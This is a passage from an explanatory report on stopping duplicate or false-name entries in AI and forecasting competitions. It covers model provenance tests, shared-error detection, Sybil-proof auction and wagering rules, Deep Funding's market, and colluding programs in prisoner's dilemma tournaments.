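A refundable deposit is easier on honest entrants, who get their money back, but it deters an owner from entering duplicates only in proportion to the chance of being caught. If the organiser catches one duplicate in ten and the only penalty is the deposit on that duplicate, the deposit has to exceed about $9,350 to outweigh a gain of $935. Few students can tie up that much for a summer, and an honest entrant whose entry is mistaken for a duplicate loses all of it. Organisers who use deposits therefore need a reliable way to recognise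 duplicates, which means examining the entries.

### Comparing weights

An organiser who receives the models can compare their weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models started training from different random weights. The method relies on the units within a layer having no natural order: shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's behaviour. If two models started independently, unit 17 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the other than to resemble unit 900, whereas the two unit 17s still resemble each other if one model is a further-trained version of the other.

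The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the best overall matching, and checks whether paired units tend to have the same index number. This gives a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the models were independent. Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share one design. It detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. In one of those pairs, one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after the two diverged.

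To check for false alarms, they trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests on the pair at each of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values, 0.027, fell below the usual 0.05 threshold, about as many as chance would produce.

An owner can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units before submitting the copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. Each layer in these models computes two sets of values and multiplies them together unit by unit, so anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches the two models' units on each set separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. It gave values near zero for every related pair and values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 unrelated pairs. It still detected the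 relationship after they replaced a block of one model with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate it, which they did for each of the model's 32 layers in turn.

These results are very good, but the test doesn't establish whether two models have different owners. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs (*distillation*). An owner who trains two models separately from scratch will therefore pass, though this costs much more for a large language model than for a small card-playing program.

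The opposite error, attributing separate competitors' entries to one owner, is likely to be more common. Most competitors adapt one of a handful of public language models instead of training their own from scratch, and the test will correctly identify all entries built on the same public model as related, whoever submitted them.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether two models in such a family are parent and child or siblings. Further training moves a model's weights in some direction, and two teams that start from the same public model usually move them in nearly unrelated directions. But measured from one team's model, the directions to the public model and to the other team's model partly coincide, because both involve undoing the first team's changes. The method compares these angles with the help of a third model from the family. On 176 language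 models in 16 families, from more than 80 organisations, its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair) was 82.4 per cent.

This could help an organiser catch an entry made by lightly retraining another entry. But with an error rate of nearly a fifth, it would wrongly flag dozens of pairs among thirty honest entries built on one public model. It also wouldn't reveal an owner who adapts the public model twice, separately, because those two entries are related in the same way as any other two built on that model.

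### Questioning a model without seeing inside it

Many entries are services that answer requests, so the organiser can't inspect their weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use only models' replies to test whether one model derives from another. They send the suspect and its supposed parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and count how often the first token of the replies matches. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect matches its supposed parent significantly more often than it matches any control, they conclude that one derives from the other.

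On more than 600 small public models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it flagged were related. Li and colleagues reran the test on their own collection and got better results, finding 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagging one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

The controls are essential because an organiser who only ranks pairs of entries by similarity may flag the wrong ones. When Zhu and colleagues compared models' predictions without controls, CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models did.

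Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the person who adapted the model isn't trying to avoid detection. In a contest that caps entries, a cheating owner has a strong incentive to avoid it. The owner might add noise to the replies, or train the copy to respond differently to anything unlike the contest's questions. The error rates above come from people who had nothing to hide, so they are probably too low for a contest with a large prize.

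Images are easier to trace than text. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, generated more than 150,000 images with 19 models and 280 requests. For each request, they converted each image into a list of numbers describing its content and style, averaged the lists for each model, and assigned a new image to the model with the nearest average. They identified the right model 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. They wanted to show that dishonest voters can recognise supposedly anonymous models, but an organiser could use the same method to look for entries whose images it can't tell apart. The method would find exact copies but miss variants, since it confused two sizes of the same Stable Diffusion model only about 3 per cent of the time.

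Other methods need resources that an organiser may not have. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes *model equality testing*, which compares the distribution of two services' replies to the same requests and suits an organiser who suspects an exact copy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests of whether one model derives from another. These tests take a lot of computation and require the original model's training data, so an organiser would have to make every submitter hand over its data.

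### Shared errors

In a contest like CAFA 5 or distilled human judgement, the organiser may receive only a list of answers from each entrant. Good lists resemble one another because they are right, so the useful evidence is in the mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The average was 42 per cent among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where random choice would give 13 per cent. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, it was 60 per cent, where random choice would give 33 per cent.

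Any threshold for suspicion has to allow for this, since most of these pairs have different makers. Kim and colleagues estimated that, with other features such as accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. Company is the closest proxy for owner in these data, and its effect is small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. Sharing a base design added about 8 points on the first leaderboard. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the entries competing for prizes will look most alike even if every owner is honest.

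Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows what an organiser can and can't distinguish. If two entries are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Researchers tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. Suppose two entries each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. They would share about 10 errors if their errors were independent, 33 at the cross-family correlation, and 42 at the within-family correlation. Exact copies would share all 100, so a clone is easy to spot. But the difference between 33 and 42 is far too small to justify accusing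 anyone, especially as individual pairs vary widely around these averages.

Very high agreement between two entries is strong evidence that they have a common origin, but it doesn't identify the owner. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An organiser who found such a pair would have good reason to ask about it, but the explanation might be a licence, a common supplier or a mistake in the records.

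The kind of error two entries share also matters, because some wrong answers attract nearly everyone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that agreement ranged from chance level to unanimity, depending on the question. A shared popular mistake is therefore weak evidence that two entries are connected, but it is much more suspicious if they repeatedly share mistakes that no other entry makes.

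Entries in distilled human judgement are numbers rather than choices between options, so the organiser would compare how far each list departs from the jury's answers, and in which direction. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Even between models from different companies, the departures from human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65. For a copied list, the correlation with the original would be close to 1. An owner could disguise two copies by adding random noise, but lowering their correlation to 0.65 would raise the mean squared error of each by about 54 per cent.

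A jury's hundred answers are enough to expose a plain copy. The organiser can also subtract the average of all submitted lists from each list and compare what remains. This check uses all million questions and needs no correct answers. An owner can avoid both checks by training two models on different parts of the data. The models will then make different errors while losing much less accuracy, and will look like the work of two honest teams that started from the same public model.

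## Setting payments so that extra identities gain nothing

An owner who trains several different models and enters them under friends' names can pass every check in the previous section. The organiser can instead choose payments under which extra names earn nothing, whoever is behind them. Such payments exist for some kinds of competition, but they restrict how the organiser can use the prize and who can afford to take part.

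### False names in auctions

In a second-price auction for one item, a bidder gains nothing by bidding under a second name, because the lower of their two bids either changes nothing or raises the price they pay. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) showed in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that this is no longer true in the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to several items sold together. Bidders state how much they value each item and each combination, and the organiser chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total for everyone else. Honest bidding is always best in this auction if nobody can use a false name.

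Suppose a rival values two items together at 8, an owner values them together at 7, and neither has any use for one alone. If both bid honestly, the rival wins and pays 7. The owner instead enters under two names and bids 8 for one item under each. These bids total 16 against the rival's 8, so the two names win both items. Without the first name's bid, the best total for everyone else would be 8. With it, everyone else still gets 8, because the second name wins its item. The first name pays nothing because its bid doesn't reduce the others' total, and the same calculation applies to the second. The owner therefore gets both items for free, whereas overbidding under one name would have won them at a price of 8.

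Using false names can save an owner money even without overbidding. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, an owner values each of two items at 7 and a rival values the pair at 12. The owner wins both items with one name or two, but pays 12 with one and 5 + 5 = 10 with two.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that changing the payment formula can't solve the problem if the organiser also wants the items to go to whoever values them most.

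1. Two separate bidders want one item each and value it at 10, while a third values the pair at 12. The two separate bidders should win. Either would still win with a bid just above 2, so a rule that rewards honesty can't charge either of them more than about 2.
2. A single owner who values each item at 10 could pose as those two bidders and pay about 4 in total. If false names are to gain nothing, the rule must charge the owner no more than that under one name.
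3. An owner who values each item at only 5 should lose to the bidder who offers 12. But by claiming to value each at 10, this owner gets both for about 4 and gains 6. The rule therefore rewards lying.

Using extra identities gains a bidder nothing in a VCG auction if each additional group of bidders adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds, for example, when the items are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. The condition fails in the examples above because the rival wants both items or neither. It must hold for the bids as well as the true values, so the organiser would have to refuse all-or-nothing bids.

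### Why only the second-price auction survives

Even with a single item, an organiser may not want the highest bidder to win every time. They might want to spread free computing time among small teams, for example, or prevent one company from winning every round. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, prove that false names rule this out under five conditions:

- A bidder who values the item at zero never has to pay (*payment normalisation*).
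- The organiser always gives out the whole item (*non-wastefulness*). It can be divisible, or the organiser can give each bidder a chance of winning it.
- The rule depends on the bids and ignores who made them (*symmetry*).
- Each bidder does best by reporting their true value, whatever the others bid (*incentive compatibility*).
- A bidder who reports truthfully never gains by adding another account, whatever that account bids (*Sybil-proofness*).

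The only rule that meets all five is the second-price auction, with ties broken evenly.

One rule that comes close to removing the gain from extra identities, but fails, gives the highest bidder a 90 per cent chance of getting the item and splits the remaining 10 per cent equally among the others. Incentive compatibility then fixes the payments, because it requires a bidder's expected gain to equal the area under the curve of their chance of winning at each possible bid, from zero up to their true value. An owner who values the item at 100 and faces one rival at 50 has a 10 per cent chance of winning with any bid below 50 and a 90 per cent chance with any bid above it, so the expected gain is 50 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 = 50.

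The owner now adds a second name that bids zero. It pays nothing and has a 5 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 5 to the owner. The gain on the original bid falls only to 50 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.9 = 47.5, so the total rises to 52.5. Nine such names would raise it to 54.5.

The general proof starts with an owner whose value is $u$ and rivals who all bid a lower amount $v$. The owner can add a name that also bids $v$. Let $n$ be the number of bidders at $v$ after this addition, and $x_n$ the probability that the owner's own bid wins. By symmetry, the new name wins with probability $(1-x_n)/n$. It pays at most $v$ per win on average, so it adds at least

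$$\frac{(u-v)(1-x_n)}{n}$$

to the owner's gain. Under a Sybil-proof rule, the owner's honest gain against $n-1$ rivals must therefore exceed the gain against $n$ rivals by at least this amount. Repeating the argument for larger and larger $n$ shows that the gain against a single rival must be at least the sum of all these amounts. The sum of $1/n$ grows without limit, but nobody can gain more than $u$. So $1-x_n$ can't stay above any fixed positive level, and against some large enough crowd at $v$ the owner must win almost certainly.

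The same is true of any bid above $v$, so by the area rule the owner gains at least $u-v$ against such a crowd. An owner with one real rival could create the same crowd using false names, so the owner's gain from bidding honestly against that one rival must also be at least $u-v$.

This minimum is also the maximum. With two bidders, one of them always gets the item, so by symmetry a bidder's chance of winning averages one half over all pairs of values between 0 and $u$. The owner's gain therefore averages $u/2$ as the rival's value varies evenly over that range. Since $u-v$ has the same average and the gain is never below $u-v$, the gain can't exceed it either. This is the second-price gain, and it leaves the lower bidder no chance of winning. Pan and colleagues extend the result to more bidders one at a time. If a lower bidder sometimes won among four, an owner tied for the highest value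 among three could profit by adding a false fourth.

More elaborate rules don't help. Suppose a symmetric procedure gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, even if that strategy uses false names. A simple Sybil-proof rule can then reach the same outcome, so the theorem covers these procedures too.

### Ways around the theorem

An organiser can avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of its conditions, and the easiest to drop is incentive compatibility. In a raffle where each dollar buys one ticket, an owner who buys 30 of 100 tickets has a 30 per cent chance of winning, however many names they use. Smaller bidders also have a chance. But a bidder's best purchase depends on what the others buy, so the organiser doesn't learn what the item is worth to anyone.

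An organiser who gives up non-wastefulness can set a minimum price, as long as it doesn't fall when more bidders join. The organiser can also use rules that sometimes give the item to nobody. Pan and colleagues construct such a rule, under which lower bidders have a chance of winning and bidders gain nothing by using false names. However, each additional bidder halves the probability that anyone gets the item. With ten bidders, the organiser would hand it over about once in a thousand attempts. Pan and colleagues don't know whether a less wasteful rule of this kind exists.

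A weaker, *Bayesian* version of Sybil-proofness allows more auction designs. It requires only that a bidder who expects everyone else to be honest and use one name doesn't gain, on average, by using extra names. Pan and colleagues give an example in which bidders who can afford a ticket enter a lottery, and the ticket price rises with the number of bidders. With five bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the price is 80. If two or more bid at least 80, one of them wins at random and pays 80. Otherwise the organiser holds a second-price auction. The lottery takes place about 26 per cent of the time. A sixth name raises the ticket price to about 83, which on average costs its owner more than the extra chance of winning is worth.

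This protection depends on owners not knowing the other bids. Suppose an owner who values the item at 100 learns that exactly two rivals will bid above 84. Entering once gives a one-in-three chance of gaining 20, or 6.7 on average, while entering twice gives a one-in-two chance of gaining 16.7, or 8.3 on average.

The theorem also fails when there are several identical items and nobody wants more than one. With two items, for example, the organiser can hold an ordinary auction if the third-highest bid is less than half the highest, and otherwise give the items to two of the top three bidders at random. A bidder could guarantee getting an item by using a second name, but would also have to pay for the second name's chance of winning, and Pan and colleagues prove that the bidder never gains by doing this. This is little help in a contest for money, because a second prize is as useful to an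 entrant as the first.

Pan and colleagues leave open which rules become possible when each false name has a cost, such as an entry fee.

### Staking money on a forecast

Most AI competitions reward accuracy rather than willingness to pay, so they need different rules. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) points out that paying submitters separately for their scores isn't Sybil-proof. If an accurate forecast earns $100, ten copies submitted under different identities earn $1,000.

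Paying each entry according to how far it beats the average of the others still rewards extra identities. If an owner scores 0.9 and two rivals score 0.6, the owner earns 0.3 with one entry. With two copies, each copy is compared with the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which is 0.7, so each earns 0.2 and the pair earns 0.4.

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, solved the problem by counting money instead of names. In their *weighted-score wagering*, each participant submits a forecast and a stake, the amount they are prepared to lose. After the event, a participant with stake $m_i$ and score $s_i$ receives

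$$m_i\left(1+s_i-\frac{\sum_j m_j s_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right).$$

The fraction is the average score, weighted by stake. Participants who score above it profit at the expense of those who score below it. Scores must lie between 0 and 1 and must reward honest forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, a suitable score is one minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

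Suppose an owner stakes $60 on a forecast of 80 per cent and a rival stakes $40 on 50 per cent. If the event happens, the owner scores 0.96 and the rival 0.75, and the weighted average is 0.876. The owner's profit is $60 × (0.96 − 0.876) = $5.04, which the rival loses. If the owner had staked $20 under each of three names, the average would still be 0.876, because $60 would still be staked on the same forecast. Each name would make $1.68, for the same total of $5.04.

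The owner might instead try a different forecast under each name. Let the owner's stakes add up to $M$ and everyone else's to $R$. Adding up the payouts gives the owner a total profit of

$$\frac{R}{M+R}\sum_{\text{own}} m_i s_i-\frac{M}{M+R}\sum_{\text{others}} m_j s_j .$$

The owner can't affect the second part by changing forecasts. The first part rises with the score of every name the owner controls, so the owner does best by reporting an honest estimate under each one. An owner who believes the probability is 80 per cent but reports 70 under one name and 90 under another lowers each name's expected score by 0.01. Lambert and colleagues note that the same holds for any group that pools its winnings.

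They also prove that essentially no other rule has five properties at once: stakes cover all payouts, participants' names don't affect payouts, honest forecasts are best, splitting a stake among accounts changes nothing, and a participant who improves their own expected payout never improves anyone else's. The organiser can still choose how to score forecasts, and that choice can depend on the total amount staked.

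These results assume that participants care only about their average winnings and don't change their minds when they see what others do. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) reports that if participants do learn from one another, honest forecasting may no longer be exactly optimal, though the bias disappears as each participant's share of the money becomes small.

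The rule can also reward people who know nothing. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues) notes that a participant can make a guaranteed profit when others disagree. Suppose two people stake $50 each on forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent. A third who stakes $50 on 50 per cent makes $3 whether the event happens or not. An organiser should therefore keep forecasts secret until entries close.

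### Testing distilled human judgement

Distilled human judgement involves no stakes and pays each list according to its weight in the combination that best fits the jury's answers. Submitting an exact copy of a list normally gains the owner nothing, because weights of 0.1 on each of two identical lists produce the same answers as a weight of 0.2 on one. The best fit and the owner's total payment therefore stay the same.

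The exception is when an owner and a rival submit identical lists, because the fit can't determine how to divide the weight between them. If the organiser's software divides it evenly, submitting a second copy raises the owner's share from a half to two thirds. The organiser can avoid this by merging identical lists before fitting the weights and paying a merged list's share only to the account that submitted it first.

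Varied copies are a more serious problem. Suppose the jury answers two questions with 0.2 and −0.2. A rival submits 0.3 and −0.1, and an owner who has no idea of the answers submits 0 and 0. The best fit gives the rival a weight of 0.8 and the owner 0.2, since mixing in some zeros brings the rival's first answer closer to the jury's. The owner then adds four variants that cover every combination of 0.2 and −0.2. One of them matches the jury exactly, so it gets all the weight and the rival gets nothing. The owner still knows nothing about the questions, but more entries give more chances of a lucky match, as with copies on a vote leaderboard.

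With 100 jury answers, covering every combination of signs would take 2¹⁰⁰ lists, but the owner needs far fewer because the organiser mixes them. If the owner adds random variations to a list 100 times and submits a mirror image of each, some mixture of the 200 lists can reproduce any answers the jury might give, provided that the variations are large enough. The owner doesn't need to know which questions the jury answered, because the variations affect all of them. The owner's lists can then fit the jury's answers perfectly without any rival's list, and whether rivals get anything depends on how the software breaks ties.

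Besides losing prize money, the organiser gets a less reliable combined list. The weights that fit the jury's hundred answers also apply to the other 999,900, where they mix random variations that nobody has checked. An organiser can detect a lucky fit by fitting the weights to half the jury's answers and testing the combination on the other half, where it will do much worse. Combining only the most accurate lists also helps because it excludes large variations, though an owner can still submit a dozen small ones.

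### Deep Funding moves from a contest to a market

Deep Funding tried the procedure on software that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a call for entries to its 2025 contest, describes about 4,300 repositories (collections of code), 50 to 70 jurors and more than $170,000 from Buterin to divide among the projects. Submitters competed for $30,000, split by weight. According to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the organisers set aside another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design, and paid prizes only to submitters who explained their method in writing. Someone who entered under five names therefore needed five believable explanations, which is less of an obstacle now that language models can write them.

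*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the organisers tested two designs side by side on 45 repositories in late 2025. Expert judges made 700 comparisons between repositories, and the organisers have published 628 of them. One design was an ordinary contest with 30 entries, in which the most accurate model determined how the funds were divided. The other was a market in which participants staked more than $10,000 on what the judges would say. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a small loss.

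Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta chose the market for later rounds, and *Deep Funding* gives four reasons. The first is that builders in a contest have an incentive to submit several models and collect a prize for whichever turns out to be accurate. They also expect a market to need less manual work, keep the values up to date and let participants concentrate on the projects they know.

The market sells a token for each repository, and the token pays out according to the share of credit that the jury eventually gives that repository. A token bought for 3 cents pays 5 cents if the jury gives the repository 5 per cent. Someone who spreads 1,000 tokens over ten accounts pays and receives the same as someone who holds them in one. Buying tokens for every possible result doesn't help either, because the losing tokens cost money. This market isn't weighted-score wagering, so the theorem of Lambert and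 colleagues doesn't cover it, but extra accounts gain nothing for the same reason: the payout depends on the money behind a prediction and not on the number of accounts.

The next round, part of a programme run by the open-source funder Gitcoin, has $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and the software they depend on. When the organisers reported on its progress, they had about 500 evaluations from 50 people, but participants had traded only $1,500.

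### What staking costs

Requiring a stake excludes good forecasters who have no money to risk. Deep Funding tries to include them by running an unstaked contest alongside the market and by lending some builders money to trade. Both measures again give people a reason to use false names.

Borrowers keep any profit and, if they lose, return only what is left. Suppose someone borrows $500 under each of two names and makes opposite bets, so that one account gains $200 and the other loses $200. They return $500 from the first account and $300 from the second, and keep the $200 profit without having risked any of their own money. Lambert and colleagues warn that rules under which nobody can lose encourage false identities. Deep Funding plans to use a contest to choose which builders receive money, so it still has to work out who is behind each entry.

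Repeated entries help in the unstaked contest too. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant describes scoring the 98 repositories by hand, then adjusting a single setting that controlled how equal the weights were. Each step towards less equal weights improved the score, until Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, had about 37 per cent of the total. The entrant did this openly under one name. But if an organiser limits attempts per account, someone with more accounts can learn more about the jury this way.

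Staking also gives wealthy participants more influence. Yeung and colleagues state that a model with more money behind it has more effect on the final weights. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) extends weighted-score wagering to a buyer who wants a combined forecast, and uses the stakes as the weights in the combination. If one participant stakes $9,000 on 20 per cent and nine others stake $100 each on 60 per cent, the stake-weighted average is 24 per cent, while the simple average is 56 per cent.

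A wealthy participant who is wrong may lose only a little money. Under Lambert and colleagues' formula, the $9,000 participant loses about $393 if the event happens. Nobody can win more than they staked, and the winners' profits come from the losers, so the loss cannot exceed the $900 that the others put in. Influence is therefore cheapest when few people have staked money on the other side.

This matters most when a participant has an interest in the decision. A repository with 1 per cent of Deep Funding's $350,000 would receive $3,500, before any share for the software it depends on. Suppose its owner could double the token's price from 1 cent to 2 by buying 10,000 tokens for $150. If the jury later confirms the original 1 per cent, the tokens pay $100. The owner loses $50 on the tokens but gains another $3,500 in funding. The organisers argue that other traders can profit from such attempts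 by selling the overpriced tokens. This works only if enough traders are watching, and $1,500 in trades suggests that few were. Yeung and colleagues also let judges examine projects whose prices look manipulated and overrule the market.

The organisers can make prices harder to move by putting more of their own money into the market. They supplied about $44,000 in the 2025 trial and got about $38,000 back. But they found that prices hardly respond to anyone, including well-informed traders, when they put in too much, and swing wildly when they put in too little. The amount they put in also affects how much each project receives.

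Reducing the influence of large stakes directly would bring the Sybil problem back. Suppose influence grows with the square root of the stake, so that $10,000 counts 100 times as much as $1 instead of 10,000 times. An owner who splits $10,000 evenly among 100 names gets an influence of 10 from each, for a total of 1,000, compared with 100 under a single name. A cap on each account's stake has the same weakness. Splitting makes no difference only if influence is proportional to money.

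An organiser can avoid this choice by weighting each participant's forecast by past accuracy instead of by stake, an option Lambert and colleagues mention. A new identity then starts with no influence, and its owner has to earn some over many rounds. But honest newcomers have to wait just as long, and a patient participant can build up good records under several identities at once.

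## Tournaments in which entries recognise their partners

Staking can make entering a forecasting contest under several names useless, but entries in a tournament win points from one another, so an owner can use some entries to raise another's score. To do this, the entries have to recognise each other, even if the organiser pairs them anonymously and they can communicate only through legal moves. Programmers solved this problem more than twenty years ago in tournaments of the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*.

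In each round of this game, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but over many rounds two cooperators do much better than two defectors. In the usual tournament, every program plays a match of about 200 rounds against every other, and the highest total wins. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two such tournaments around 1980. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both.

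Suppose a helper cooperates for 200 rounds while its partner defects. The partner scores 1,000 points, whereas two programs that always cooperate with each other score 600 each. If the helper defects against everyone else, a rival that defects back scores only 200 against it, so each helper can put its partner 800 points ahead of such a rival.

### The 2004 anniversary tournament

Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, and two colleagues recreated Axelrod's tournament in 2004. They invited researchers to submit more than one program each and received 223 entries, many from one team at the University of Southampton. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported 60 Southampton programs. However, the team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), gives four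 groups of 28, or 112 programs, which is just over half the field.

The Southampton programs opened each match with a prearranged sequence of moves. A helper that recognised its group's leader then cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Against strangers, helpers always defected. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the top placings in the standard league:

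| Place | Program | Submitted by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | a standard program | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT | Slany and Kienreich | 96,291 |

Southampton's helpers finished at the bottom. In a second league, where the software introduced random errors into the moves, a Southampton leader won with 13 per cent more points than the best rival.

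The helpers probably also changed the order of the honest entries. GRIM cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects for the rest of the match, so it wastes very few moves cooperating with a helper. OmegaTitForTat keeps trying to restore cooperation and loses points each time. Slany and Kienreich, who wrote OmegaTitForTat, think this difference explains why GRIM placed high. Rankings in this game depend heavily on which other programs enter. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes thousands of simulated tournaments in which programs that did well in Axelrod's setting often failed against more varied opponents.

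### Was it fair?

The University of Southampton announced that its programs had won because they could "collude, rather than compete". Kendall told Grossman that nothing in the rules prevented this, but conceded that, with multiple entries allowed, it was hard to tell whether the winning strategy would beat tit-for-tat in Axelrod's original format. *Iterated PD*, a blog post by Bertram (2004), described the result, and the economist John Quiggin questioned in the comments whether the team had really "won".

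Slany and Kienreich complained instead that the organisers had admitted only one of the 11,110 numbered clones they submitted with a leader, even though an organiser had responded encouragingly to the idea. They calculated that another 100 clones would have given ADEPT 196,291 points, against 137,057 for the best Southampton program. They had also submitted programs in the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, in an email with deliberate mistakes, and the organisers apparently didn't notice.

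Southampton broke no rule, so there was no good reason to take away its prize, a $50 cheque and a small plaque. The organisers were less fair to Slany and Kienreich, because they imposed an unannounced limit on clones. But the bigger problem was that the tournament no longer measured which program played best.

### Recognising a partner despite errors

Random errors ought to make a prearranged opening unreliable. Rogers and colleagues treated this as a standard problem in information theory, that of sending a message over a noisy channel. Write the opening as a string of $L$ ones and zeros, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. One string identifies the leader and another identifies helpers. Averaged over all possible choices of strings, the probability that a stranger plays neither by accident is

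$$P_d = 1-\frac{2}{2^L} .$$

If each move has a probability $\gamma$ of going wrong, two partners recognise each other only when both complete their strings without an error, which has probability

$$P_r = (1-\gamma)^{2L} .$$

A longer opening excludes more strangers but is more likely to contain an error. In the team's simulations, the best length was about seven moves when there were no errors. With one error in ten moves, partners using seven-move openings would recognise each other only 23 per cent of the time, and the best length fell to three. At that length, partners still recognised each other only 53 per cent of the time, and a quarter of strangers passed as partners.

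The team improved on this with *error-correcting codes*, which add extra moves so that the valid strings differ from one another in several places. A string with a few errors is then still closer to the intended one than to any other. If a code uses $n$ moves and can correct $t$ errors, the probability of recognition becomes

$$P_r=\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t}\binom{n}{k}\gamma^k(1-\gamma)^{n-k}\right]^2 .$$

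A Hamming code, which turns four moves into seven and corrects one error, raised recognition to 72 per cent. A BCH code, which turns five moves into fifteen and corrects three errors, raised it to 89 per cent and mistook only 6 per cent of strangers for partners. Fifteen moves are a small part of a 200-move match. Southampton used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code when the organisers repeated the tournament in 2005.

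A program has little chance to learn a leader's opening and imitate it to exploit the helpers, because it meets each opponent only once. Southampton's helpers also checked that a supposed fellow helper kept cooperating, and began to defect if it didn't.

### How many helpers a leader needs

Slany and Kienreich derive the number of helpers needed when there are no errors. Suppose the best honest program averages $A$ points per round against ordinary opponents and the leader averages $B$. The leader gets 5 points per round from each helper, while the honest program gets 1. Ignoring the few moves spent on recognition, a leader with $m$ helpers among $n$ programs comes out ahead if

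$$B(n-m)+5m > A(n-m)+m ,$$

which simplifies to

$$m>\frac{A-B}{4+A-B}\,n .$$

In a field of 223, a leader that is as good as the best honest program needs only one helper. A leader that is 0.1 points per round worse needs six, and one that is 0.5 points worse needs 25. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told Grossman that about 20 colluding programs would have been enough.

Rogers and colleagues simulated small teams against 18 standard programs. Each team's leader played tit-for-tat against strangers, although that strategy came only sixth among the 18 when moves could go wrong. The table shows how often a team member won. In the last four columns, one move in ten went wrong.

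| Team size, including leader | League, no errors | League, with errors | Ecological | Remove worst overall | Remove worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 48% | 61% | 77% | 46% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 77% | 100% | 49% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 88% | 100% | 51% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 94% | 100% | 55% |

The last three columns show formats that other researchers had proposed to weaken such teams. All repeat the league many times. In the *ecological* format, programs that score well get more copies in the next league. *Remove worst overall* drops the program with the lowest total over all leagues so far, while *remove worst* drops the one with the lowest score in the latest league.

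### Whether an organiser can recognise collusion

Slany and Kienreich prove that recognising collusion is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no checking program can give the right answer in every case. Under their simplified definition, two programs collude if, after $i$ opening moves, one defects $j$ times in a row while the other cooperates $j$ times in a row. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

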